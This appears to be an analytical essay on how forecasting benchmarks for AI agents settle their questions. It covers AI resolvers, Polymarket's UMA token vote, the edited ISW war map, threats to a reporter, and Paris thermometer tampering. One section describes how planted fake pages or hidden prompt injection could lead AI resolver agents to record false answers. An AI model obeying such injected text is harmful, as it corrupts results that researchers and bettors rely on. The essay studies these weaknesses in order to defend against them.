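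Second-level questions give partial credit using F1, which balances the share of an agent's answers that are correct against the share of correct answers it found. If three films qualify and the agent names two of them, it scores 0.8. If someone removes the third film from the page before the program checks it, the score rises to 1.

Chai and colleagues' results suggest that the competition is close. In the first three weeks of September 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 averaged 84.65% on first-level questions and one of their own models averaged 82.89%, a difference of about one answer in 57. The many sources make it hard to corrupt the benchmark as a whole, but someone interested in a single question may need to alter only one of the 195 websites.

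### AI models as question writers and resolvers

With so many different websites, writing a separate script for every question is impractical. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use AI agents with web search to write the questions and, months later, to resolve them. The team works at FutureSearch, which builds AI research and forecasting tools.

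The question-writing process began with 2,500 "seeds", short texts used to suggest subjects. The seeds were 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. An agent read each seed, searched the web for background and proposed one to seven questions, which produced 14,073 drafts. Another agent then gave each draft precise resolution criteria.

Further agents checked whether each question was worth asking, whether it was ambiguous and whether an AI agent could resolve it. A question had to get the top rating on all three counts. Removing duplicates then left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts. They included whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve a certain eye drug by the end of 2025, and whether New Zealand would recognise a Palestinian state.

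The questions concerned events up to December 31, 2025, and the resolvers started work in mid-January. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question separately. If all three agreed, the system used their answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 researched the question as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five.

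To check these answers, an experienced human forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had got four wrong. One false yes and one false no were ordinary mistakes, and the other two were questions that the system should have annulled. The authors estimate the error rate as

(4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%.

The extra numbers come from assuming, before looking at the sample, that every error rate is equally likely. With only 100 questions checked, the 95% interval is wide, from 1.6% to 9.8%.

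The same method suggests that 3.9% of the questions, or about 58 of the 1,499, should have been annulled. The system annulled only five, so it probably gave definite answers to dozens of questions that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues say that their questions need annulment less often than those on Metaculus, where the historical rate is about 8%. This may be true, but their interval reaches 8.4%, so the sample does not rule out a rate as high as Metaculus's.

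All five annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents would have annulled nothing because, according to the paper, they tended to believe the short extracts in Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. On a question about whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website between October 15 and December 31, Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date in that period and answered. Claude either recognised that the current page could not settle the question or found copies from that period in an internet archive.

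Errors at this rate do not necessarily invalidate a comparison between models. The best forecaster in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134, against 0.149 for GPT-5. To erase that gap, someone would have needed about 56 false answers in GPT-5's favour on questions where the two forecasts differed by 20 percentage points. The resolver may have made more mistakes than that by accident, but random mistakes should help each model about as often as they hurt it. However, Gemini 3 Pro was also the main resolver. If it misread the same kinds of evidence when forecasting and when resolving, some errors would have counted in its favour.

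### How false web text could mislead an AI resolver

Bosse and colleagues call forecasting an "ungameable" measure of intelligence, but that is only true if nobody can influence the answers. Their accuracy check did not test what would happen if someone tried to influence them.

One question the study describes as hard to resolve was whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing, or publish a tender, for an East African extension of Blue-Raman, an undersea cable project. If nothing happened, few people would report that, so a fake announcement could be the only page that seemed to answer the question directly. Most of the study's questions resolved as no, and a forger targeting the obscure ones among them would have little genuine reporting to compete with.

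Using three agents protects against this less than it seems to. Voting works well against mistakes that agents make independently, but if all three search the same web with the same model, they may all find the fake announcement and believe it. Claude would then not review the question, because the system uses Claude as a tiebreaker only when the Gemini agents disagree.

A forger could also put instructions for the model in a web page, sometimes in text that people can't see. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the model follows the instructions as if they came from its user, it might resolve the question incorrectly even when everything visible on the page is accurate.

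Experiments suggest that language models can be easy to mislead in these ways. Wei Zou and colleagues, in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), added five false passages for each question they targeted to a collection of millions of texts. About 90% of the time, models that searched the collection then gave the false answer the researchers had chosen. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), found that models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored signs that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Zeng and colleagues also listed vulnerability to fake web pages among the weaknesses of the forecasting agents they studied on FutureX.

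These results don't measure how often attacks on today's resolvers would succeed. The first two studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and adding passages to a fixed collection is easier than getting a fake page into a search engine's top results. A resolver that accepts only named official websites would also ignore most planted pages if it followed its instructions, but Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often didn't follow them.

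Human checks are practical if they focus on the answers that are easiest to fake. At 13 minutes per question, a person would need about 325 hours to resolve all 1,499. Checking only the 436 that the system resolved as yes would take about 94 hours and would cover every case in which a fake announcement had led the system to record an event that hadn't happened.

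## Polymarket's token vote and the AI benchmarks that copy its answers

Benchmarks can avoid the work of settling questions by copying answers from a betting market. ForecastBench does this for its Polymarket questions, and a newer benchmark called Foresight Arena takes all its questions and answers from Polymarket. On Polymarket's international site, the company usually leaves disputed answers to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, some of whom have also bet on the answer.

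### From a proposed answer to a vote

Once an event is over, someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. Other people have two hours to dispute the answer. If nobody does, it stands, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward, and each winning share pays $1.

Anyone who disputes the answer must put up a bond equal to the proposer's. According to Polymarket, the first dispute leads only to a new proposal, but a second sends the question to UMA holders. They debate it on Discord, a chat service, for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed question usually takes four to six days to settle. A proposer who answered wrongly or too early loses the bond.

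Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote over the previous 12 months. But in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) counted 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

### Why voters follow the majority

UMA holders lock up their tokens as a deposit, called a stake, and get one vote per token. Voters in the majority receive part of the other voters' stakes. The system doesn't check votes against an independent answer, so voters do best by predicting how everyone else will vote.

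Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* defends this design. Strangers who need to agree on an answer will usually find the truth easiest to settle on. If an attacker buys tokens to push a false answer, others can profit by buying tokens and voting against it. Holders also want people to trust the votes, because the token's value depends on that trust. Voters can also use judgment, which a script can't. According to PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial guide, they disregard data from a source they suspect someone has hacked or manipulated.

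The design works less well when voters expect the majority to be wrong. Suppose a voter is sure the true answer is no but thinks there is a 70% chance that most votes will go to yes. The voter then has a 70% chance of being penalized for voting no, but only a 30% chance for voting yes. UMA tries to prevent collusion by having voters vote in secret and reveal their votes later, but large holders can still announce on Discord how they will vote.

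A bet on the answer gives a voter another motive. Devor examined a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the answer, and those voters always voted the way they had bet. This doesn't prove that the bets influenced the votes, because someone who believes the answer is yes may well bet on yes and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the votes in question had not changed any result. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts.

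Polymarket argues that the penalties make it costly to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever else a voter owns. But when UMA introduced its current voting system in 2023, it set the penalty for a wrong vote at 0.1% of the voter's stake. At that rate, someone who staked a million tokens, worth about $510,000 in May 2026, would lose about $510. If the same person held 10,000 yes shares, a yes result would pay $10,000. Voting yes against the expected majority would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a yes result by more than about five percentage points.

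### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, people traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. A deal had seemed close in February but fell through, and the two sides did not sign one until April 30. UMA voters nevertheless settled the market as "yes".

Vladimir S., a crypto security researcher, called this an attack. He alleged that one large holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, to profit from a false answer. A Polymarket user known as Tenadome replied that no such manipulator existed, and that the large holders who decided every dispute had also decided this one. Tenadome said these holders did not bet on Polymarket and had ignored its guidance because they wanted to collect their rewards and avoid penalties.

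Astral Codex Ten's version has elements of both. Voters had already rejected the February agreement as insufficient. A group holding yes shares then waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, and flooded the discussion with arguments that the agreement counted. A Polymarket employee recommended no with two minutes left, too late for voters to change course. The company then switched its recommendation to yes, and the final vote was 99% yes.

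The last detail is hard to square with what Polymarket told its users afterwards, which was that the result had gone against its clarification. It refused refunds because, it said, this was not a market failure. (In another dispute, Devor reports, the company did refund traders after publicly disagreeing with the vote.)

The large holder's quarter of the votes could not have produced a 99% majority by itself. Even if that holder was trying to cheat, most of the other voters must also have voted yes, either because the arguments persuaded them or because they expected yes to win. For the vote to have been an attack, the large holder must also have profited from a yes result, and the vote count alone is not enough to establish that. Whoever was responsible, the minerals market is a case of swaying the resolver, since nobody had changed the event or forged a record of it.

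### A clarification that reversed the expected result

Polymarket can also influence a vote openly, by adding a clarification to a question's rules while people are still betting. One such clarification helped decide a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to Chinese President Xi Jinping in March 2026.

Two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed a conversation. On March 29 a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced on Discord that they would vote yes on whether the two leaders had spoken in March, and the market's probability of yes rose to 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the leaders had spoken that month. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market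 resolved as no.

Polymarket may well have read the evidence correctly, but voters who want to match the majority have a strong reason to follow its clarification even when they disagree with it, because they know other voters will see it too.

*Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World*, a blog post by someone who had bet on the losing side, describes a similar reversal in May 2026. The question was whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would become public by May 8. A judge released a purported note on May 6, and early votes strongly favoured yes. Polymarket then pointed out that the cited articles said experts had not directly authenticated the note, and the final vote was no. The original rules required credible reports that Epstein had written the note but didn't mention direct authentication. Polymarket says clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of a question,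 but a forecaster who answered on May 1 could not have known how strictly the company would interpret this question.

### The price of a majority

In May 2026, UMA traded at about 51 cents, 98% below its peak. All the tokens together were worth roughly $46 million, which implies a supply of about 90 million, but far fewer take part in votes. *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a June 2026 proposal, gives voter rewards as 0.130 tokens a second, or about 4.1 million a year. A voter replied that this was 20% of the amount staked, so about 20 million tokens were presumably staked. The minerals figures also imply about 20 million votes, since 5 million was said to be a quarter of the total.

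| Tokens | Cost or value at 51 cents | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $2.6 million | Cast a quarter of 20 million votes |
| Just over 10 million, from existing voters | $5.1 million | Win a vote of 20 million |
| Just over 20 million, newly bought | $10.2 million | Outvote all existing voters |

*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a June 2026 dispute over whether an interim agreement met a market's requirement for a "permanent" peace. The amount in that market was more than seven times the value of all UMA tokens a month earlier.

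An attacker could not collect the full $345 million, because a market's headline figure often counts the same share several times as people trade it, and an attacker profits only from shares that someone will sell. Suppose the attacker bought 15 million shares in the losing answer at 10 cents each. The shares would cost $1.5 million and pay $15 million if the vote went the attacker's way. The $13.5 million profit would cover the $10.2 million spent on tokens even if the tokens became worthless. But few markets have 15 million losing shares for sale at that price, and buying more than a fifth of all UMA tokens would also raise the price of the tokens.

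Bribing existing voters, or persuading them as the yes side reportedly did in the minerals market, could cost much less. Polymarket's ability to issue a clarification is probably a better defence against a large attack than the price of the tokens, but it also makes the system more reliant on the company than the idea of a decentralised vote suggests. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

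### Changes to the process in 2025 and 2026

UMA holders approved the main reform on August 6, 2025. It replaced open proposals with a list of approved proposers, although Polymarket's guide still says anyone can propose an answer. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) says the first list had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy.

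This should reduce the number of premature or careless proposals. PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle* traces support for the idea to a case in which two proposers lost $32,250 in bonds. But anyone can still dispute an answer, and *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which proposes the change, leaves disputes to UMA's voters. The change would not have stopped those voters from betting on the minerals market or voting carelessly.

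In July 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited new software connecting UMA to the second version of Polymarket's market contracts, the programs that hold bets and pay winners. The software keeps a permanent public history of rule clarifications, so anyone can check what changed and when. Administrators can adjust the bond for an individual question, so they could require more than $750 when millions of dollars are at stake. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market directly if the normal process gets stuck. The auditors found no critical or high-severity flaws, but they assumed administrators would act honestly and excluded the voting system from the audit.

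The June 2026 proposal would cut voter rewards to 0.095 tokens a second, or about 3 million a year. The voter who replied complained that voting was already time-consuming and that the penalty for missing a vote was too high. If lower rewards drive away people who vote only to earn them, an attacker will need fewer tokens to win a vote.

### Kalshi's in-house decisions

Polymarket's rival Kalshi has no token vote. Its staff decide whether an event meets the written criteria, and the company has the final say, so an attacker can't buy votes and a decision doesn't depend on how many people follow a Discord discussion. Kalshi told Devor that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario.

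That didn't prevent a dispute over how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The criteria required Kalshi to settle the market when a major news source published viewing figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, the New York Times published preliminary figures shortly after the ceremony without labelling them preliminary. It reported higher figures the next day, but Kalshi stuck with the first report. This followed the rules as written, but people who had bet on the correct number got nothing.

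The case shows that one early error in a named source can decide a Kalshi market even if the source corrects it within a day. In-house resolution also requires bettors to trust the company's staff and their reading of its rules. The case doesn't show that Polymarket's system is better, because a large group of voters might have made the same choice.

### How Foresight Arena inherits Polymarket's answers

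In each round of Foresight Arena, AI agents forecast the answers to about seven popular Polymarket questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) plan 50 rounds, or about 350 predictions per agent. The scores they published in April 2026 came from a simulation, with results from real models to follow.

Each agent submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts to a blockchain, a hard-to-alter public ledger. It reveals the forecasts after the deadline, and a program checks them against the fingerprint. This stops agents from copying one another or changing their answers later. The program then reads the outcomes from a contract called the Gnosis Conditional Token Framework and calculates the scores.

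Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this process "trustless" because no organiser can alter the results. But the Gnosis contract stores whatever answer Polymarket's resolution process sends it, including any answer from a UMA vote, without checking it against events. A false yes in the minerals market would have reached the benchmark as a yes, and the blockchain would have preserved the error. They acknowledge that their benchmark "inherits the security properties of Polymarket's own resolution infrastructure".

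If 0.21% of markets go to a vote, a random set of 350 markets has roughly an even chance of including at least one that does. The real chance is probably higher, because Foresight Arena picks heavily traded and trending markets, where more people have a reason to dispute an answer.

The benchmark reports a Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which compares an agent with the market price much as ForecastBench's adjusted score does. If an agent forecast 0.9 when the price was 0.2, a false yes would again raise its score on that question by 1.4, and so raise its average over 350 questions by 0.004. In the simulation, the top three agents beat the market by 0.0049, 0.0041 and 0.0034, so one false answer could have moved the third into first place. An agent would need about five false answers to create a false lead of 0.02 over the market, the smallest edge the benchmark is designed to detect reliably.

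Delays also affect scores, because the benchmark leaves out unresolved markets. If the program calculates a round's scores during a vote, the disputed question won't count. Polymarket's move to new contracts could have a similar effect. In its list of software changes, Polymarket now distinguishes markets on the older Gnosis contract from those on version 2. A benchmark that reads only the older contract won't find answers to the newer questions.

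### When a benchmark disagrees with an inherited answer

Benchmark organisers can't overturn a UMA vote, but they can decide how to use the result. The simplest policy is to accept every answer and explain that the benchmark measures how well agents predict Polymarket's resolutions. This is consistent, but agents then have to forecast clarifications and voters' behaviour as well as events.

Organisers could instead substitute their own answer when they think the voters were wrong. That would fix an obvious error, but it would also give them the power that Foresight Arena is designed to take away, and they might be tempted to use it when a favoured model was losing. The program's scores on the blockchain would not change, but anyone could recalculate the results with different answers because the forecasts are public.

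A third policy would be to exclude every market that goes to a vote, under a rule announced before the round begins. Polymarket's data service now reports disputes and clarifications, so a program could apply the rule. The benchmark would lose few questions at a rate of 0.21%. But the rule would give people a way to remove a bad forecast. Someone whose agent had forecast 0.9 on a question that was about to resolve as no could dispute two correct proposals, lose about $1,500 in bonds and erase a Brier score of 0.81 from the agent's record.

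It would be safer to publish scores with and without disputed markets, and to have a person who can't see the forecasts check each disputed answer. If a model leads only when the disputed markets count, readers will know its lead depends on a few disputed votes.

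## An edited war map and a threatened reporter

In the Polymarket disputes over the Ukraine minerals deal and the Epstein note, people argued about how to interpret unaltered reports. But in November 2025, someone at a Washington think tank altered a war map that Polymarket was using to settle a bet. In March 2026, gamblers tried to make an Israeli reporter rewrite a few sentences about a missile.

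### A street corner in Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) publishes an interactive map of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Polymarket uses it to settle bets on the fighting. In the autumn of 2025, as Russian troops approached the eastern town of Myrnohrad, one contract asked whether Russia would capture it by November 15. A yes required only that ISW's map show any part of the intersection of Vatutina and Puhachova streets in red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time that day, according to the wording reproduced on Polymarket Explorer, a site that displays trading records.

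Someone at ISW marked the intersection red on its map. Polymarket settled the contract as yes and paid the winners, and by the next morning the red marking was gone. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* notes that there had been no sign of a Russian advance there and that Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the article appeared.

Published times for the edit conflict. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, which broke the story, puts the false advance on the map just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. in Washington) on November 15. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, dates the edit to the night of November 15–16, Eastern Time. The deadline fell during that night, so the institute's date does not establish whether the edit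 was made in time.

Two clauses in the contract also supported opposite answers. One excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", while the other kept the answer at yes if Russia captured the intersection and then lost it. A red mark that vanished overnight could be an error or a lost position, and only ISW could say which. It did so on November 17, after Polymarket had paid out. A rival Ukrainian map, DeepStateMap, might have helped an unsure resolver, but the contract allowed its use only if ISW's map became unavailable.

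According to news reports, bettors wagered $1.3 million and could make a profit of up to 33,000%. A bettor would have made that much by paying about 0.3 cents each for shares that paid $1, which would turn $100 into $33,100. Someone would have had to sell 33,100 shares at that price, and the reports don't establish how many people bought at it.

The $1.3 million in the headline of Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025) was the amount traded, not one person's winnings, as the headline implies. It probably covers contracts with several deadlines, since the November 15 contract accounts for only $289,000 of trading and Polymarket Explorer lists another $293,000 for an October 31 contract on the same intersection.

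A benchmark that copied this answer would have given better forecasters worse scores. Someone who agreed with the market at 0.3% would have received a Brier score of 0.994 instead of almost zero, while someone who said 5% would have received 0.903. The first forecaster would have finished 281 points behind the second under the logarithmic formula that Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals.

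### Who made the edit, and why

ISW apologised for the edit, which it called "unauthorized and unapproved." It said the edit was gone before normal work began on November 16 and had not affected later maps. The statement did not mention betting. The next day, according to Responsible Statecraft, ISW removed a geospatial researcher's name from its website and its list of map creators. An unnamed source told the magazine that ISW had fired the person responsible, but ISW did not confirm this or say whether it had investigated.

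The edit's location makes a betting motive plausible, because few people other than bettors had a reason to care about that street corner. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* states in its full headline that the purpose was to rig bets. But ISW's statement gives no motive, and there appears to be no public evidence that the researcher placed a bet, took money from a bettor or knew one. An employee testing a change that colleagues had not approved could have made the same edit, though the timing would then be quite a coincidence.

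Some bettors suspect an earlier case. On October 29, shortly before another market settled, ISW's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in Kupiansk, while two competing maps did not. This is weak evidence, since honest mapmakers often disagree about a front line. Responsible Statecraft also reports a saying among Polymarket's gamblers that they credit skill when they win and call the market rigged when they lose.

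### New rules for the same map

ISW now puts a note on the map while its staff are editing it and replaces that note with another when the day's version is final. Only the final version counts as ISW's official assessment.

Polymarket tightened its wording too. Accrue's *Will Russia capture all of Rodynske by...?* reproduces the rules for a later contract, which require red shading to "persist through the next full ISW daily update cycle". The Myrnohrad edit would have failed this test because ISW removed it before the next day's work, but a false edit that colleagues overlooked would still pass. The rule may also create a new opportunity for someone who wants the contract to resolve "no", because removing a genuine red mark for one update could delay a "yes" past the deadline.

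Nasha Niva reported in December that Polymarket was still taking bets on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by the end of the month. Polymarket had already paid people who bet on a capture in November.

ISW told 404 Media that it "emphatically" did not consent to the use of its maps for betting. DeepState, which makes the fallback map, also objected. According to Meduza (2025), the makers of a site called Polyglobe apologised and removed DeepState's map after DeepState complained. Polymarket still named both maps in its rules for a spring 2026 contract, *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?* (Polymarket Explorer). Polymarket therefore depends on organisations that never agreed to settle its bets. They have no duty to bettors to announce mistakes quickly or to stop their own staff from betting.

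### A missile outside Beit Shemesh

On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, something exploded in woodland about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the Times of Israel's military correspondent, reported on the newspaper's liveblog that a missile had hit open ground and injured nobody. Fabian describes what happened next in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (2026).

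Polymarket was taking bets on which dates Iran would strike Israel. Intercepted missiles didn't count, even if they landed in Israel and caused damage, so the answer for March 10 depended on whether what exploded that day was a live warhead or only the remains of a missile that Israel had shot down.

Fabian had good grounds for reporting a warhead. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had told him it was one, and a video showed an explosion he considered far too large for fragments. But *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, notes that the IDF's daily summary did not mention a strike, as one bettor pointed out on Discord. The Post asked the IDF about the blast six days after it happened, and a spokesperson had nothing to add. *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story*,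 a Particle.news digest, says the IDF later confirmed that the missile got through, but neither Fabian's account nor the Post's includes a public confirmation.

### A forged email, a colleague and a countdown

The first request reached Fabian that same Tuesday, when a man calling himself Aviv wrote that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their reports and politely asked him to do the same. "Daniel" wrote on Wednesday and wanted the change made that night. By Thursday, Fabian was getting similar questions by email and on Discord and X, and he noticed that some came from Polymarket bettors.

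Then a forged screenshot of Fabian's exchange with Daniel began to circulate. It showed Fabian writing that the IDF had confirmed an interception and that a correction was coming. The emails were meant to get Fabian to change his article, but the forgery could have affected the resolution even if he left the article alone, because UMA voters who believed a correction was coming might have disregarded his report. The forgery could also have moved the price long enough for someone to sell.

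A journalist at another outlet also passed on to Fabian an acquaintance's request for the change, without knowing why he wanted it. When confronted by the journalist, the acquaintance admitted that he had bet on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian. This approach was less frightening than the threats that followed but perhaps more likely to work, because a reporter has little reason to distrust a routine question from a colleague.

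Shortly after midnight on Sunday, "Haim" gave Fabian half an hour to change the report. He wrote that if Fabian made "us" lose $900,000, they would spend at least that much to "finish" him. Alternatively, Fabian could end the matter "with money in your pocket". In later messages, Haim described Fabian's neighbourhood and family and counted down the minutes. Another caller posed as a lawyer looking into Fabian's supposed market manipulation. Fabian went to the police, who opened an investigation. Haim sent more threats early on Monday.

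Fabian made the story public later that day. Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer the newspaper's questions about whether the police had been in touch, it could help identify suspects or it knew of similar incidents. The threats then stopped. In Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it*, Fabian credits his article and the police with ending them. He says the police know who sent the messages. No arrest appears to have been publicly reported.

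### From $200,000 to $23 million

Reports of the money involved differ by a factor of more than 100, mainly because they measure different things:

| Amount | Where it comes from | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Washington Post analysis, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Money at stake when March 10 ended |
| $7 million | The same analysis | Further bets during the dispute |
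| Over $14 million | Fabian | All bets on the March 10 answer, by about March 16 |
| $23.1 million | Calcalist | All bets, perhaps at a later date or with other dates included |
| $900,000 | Haim's message | The loss he claimed that he and others faced |

Most of the spread exists because some totals count resold shares more than once, but this may not explain the gap between $14 million and $23.1 million. Nobody has confirmed Haim's figure.

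People bet most of the money after the explosion, when they were betting on how UMA's voters would rule. Each new bet increased the incentive to interfere. The Post found two accounts that would each win about $400,000 if the market resolved no, and two that would win $1.6 million and $1.3 million if it resolved yes. The yes side therefore had good reason to expose the forged screenshot and defend the article, but this didn't protect Fabian from someone who expected to lose money.

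In mid-March, while the answer was still in dispute, Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026) showed the market's probability of yes at 99.75%. News coverage of the threats does not report how the market finally settled. A yes settlement seems likely, but the market on whether Trump had talked to Xi reached 96.5% before voters settled it as no.

### When the consensus is one reporter

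Calcalist describes a rule under which a strike counted only if officials or a consensus of the media confirmed it. Such a rule protects well against reports of events that didn't happen, because a forger has to get several outlets to repeat the claim. It would probably have stopped the Myrnohrad edit from working, since no news organisation was reporting a Russian advance at that street corner.

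The rule offers much less protection against the removal of a true report. According to the Post, bettors on no would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. They could win without any article claiming that Israel had intercepted the missile, as long as there was too little reporting that it hadn't. Fabian's report was the one that mattered on this detail. By the time Haim wrote, the 48 hours were over, so a correction would have helped him only by convincing voters that the earlier confirmation was a mistake.

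Counting outlets can hide this dependence on one person. Daniel complained that the *Economic Times*, an Indian news site, was already quoting Fabian, so a resolver who found both articles might have thought that two newsrooms had checked the story. Suppose each of three outlets has a one in ten chance of getting a detail wrong. If they check it separately, all three will be wrong in about one case in 1,000, but if two copy the first, all three will be wrong in one case in ten.

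The video was independent evidence, and Fabian could not have withdrawn it from everyone who had seen it. But few voters can tell a warhead from falling debris in dashcam footage, so most would sensibly defer to a military correspondent and would probably have believed his correction too. He told the Post that he had wondered, "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter", though Calcalist reports that he insisted he never considered it. He decided that the bettors would only come back with more demands. If he had given in, a person or an AI model settling the question later would have found an article with what looked like a routine correction.

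A new Polymarket contract on Iranian strikes opened on March 17, the day after Fabian's story appeared. Its rules, as reproduced by CryptoRank (2026), list official government or military statements as the first source, followed by international bodies and a consensus of major media. It is unclear whether the threats prompted this wording. The new wording might not have helped at Beit Shemesh, where the IDF's confirmation reached the public through Fabian, and a strike that is still unconfirmed after three days continues to count as "no".

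### Bribes that nobody reports

ISW's staff corrected their map within hours, but Polymarket had already paid. The Beit Shemesh market stayed open for nearly a week, which gave voters time to examine the evidence and bettors time to pressure Fabian. Extra time is useful when an organisation is likely to find its own mistake, as ISW did, but less so when the record is already correct and one person can change it.

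Polymarket's guidelines forbid trading on nonpublic information and, according to Fortune (2026), trading on anything that would affect a real event's outcome. The company published stricter rules against insider trading in March 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) reported the arrest of a man accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, after Polymarket had referred a suspicious user to the authorities. Such rules work best when the insider places the bet, but a mapmaker could take cash from a bettor without having a Polymarket account.

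Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) that the stakes meant to reward people for finding the truth can also pay them to corrupt it. The Fabian case clearly shows this incentive, though the attempt failed. The motive for the map edit remains unproven. Neither case is much evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Fabian told Calcalist that other journalists may already have changed articles for bettors. Such a change would look like a routine correction, and both the journalist and the bettor would have good reason to keep quiet.

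## A Paris thermometer and five-minute Bitcoin contracts

A brief change in a number can decide some bets, whereas the false mark at Myrnohrad stayed on the map overnight and the pressure on Emanuel Fabian lasted for days. In April 2026, two short jumps in one thermometer's readings decided Polymarket contracts on the weather in Paris. That spring, traders also appear to have decided a few hundred Bitcoin bets by pushing the price up or down for about ten seconds.

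### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until mid-April, it resolved them using a single Météo-France sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that on April 6, after an afternoon of about 18°C, the reading jumped to 22°C at around 7 p.m. and then fell back.

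On April 15 the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) adds that humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time, as it would if something had warmed the air around the sensor. Each jump set the station's high for that day.

DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* and NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) identify some of the winning accounts:

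| Account | Date | Bet on the day's high | Stake | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaqin | April 6 | 21°C (other reports say 22°C) | $735 | Won nearly $14,000 |
| Hoaqin | April 6 | Not 18°C | Not reported | Won $2,200 |
| xX25Xx | April 15 | Above 18°C | $119 | Profit of $21,398 |
| Jiuzhou | April 15 | 22°C | $500 | Turned into over $3,000 |

Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) says an unknown user made around $34,000. That is roughly the sum of the largest wins on the two evenings, which went to accounts with different names. One person may have controlled both accounts, but nobody has shown this publicly.

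The account xX25Xx paid about half a cent for each share that returned $1, so other traders must have thought the day's high was almost certain to be 18°C. NPR reports that the stake was 20 times the account's typical bet and that the trader later deleted the account.

### What points to tampering

Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it had relied on an analysis of the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but has not said publicly what those findings were.

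Nearby thermometers provide the best public evidence. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the April 15 jump. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, said the spikes at Charles de Gaulle did not appear in any neighbouring observations. A faulty sensor could also produce an isolated spike, but two in ten days, both on evenings when people won long-shot bets, would be quite a coincidence. The physical findings make an ordinary fault even less likely.

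The method is still only rumoured. Users of weather and betting forums suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer. Hallali told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the housing for a few minutes would be enough, which makes the rumour plausible but doesn't confirm it. Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* that investigators were also considering digital interference. No public evidence shows that any of the winning bettors touched the sensor, and no arrest appears to have been reported.

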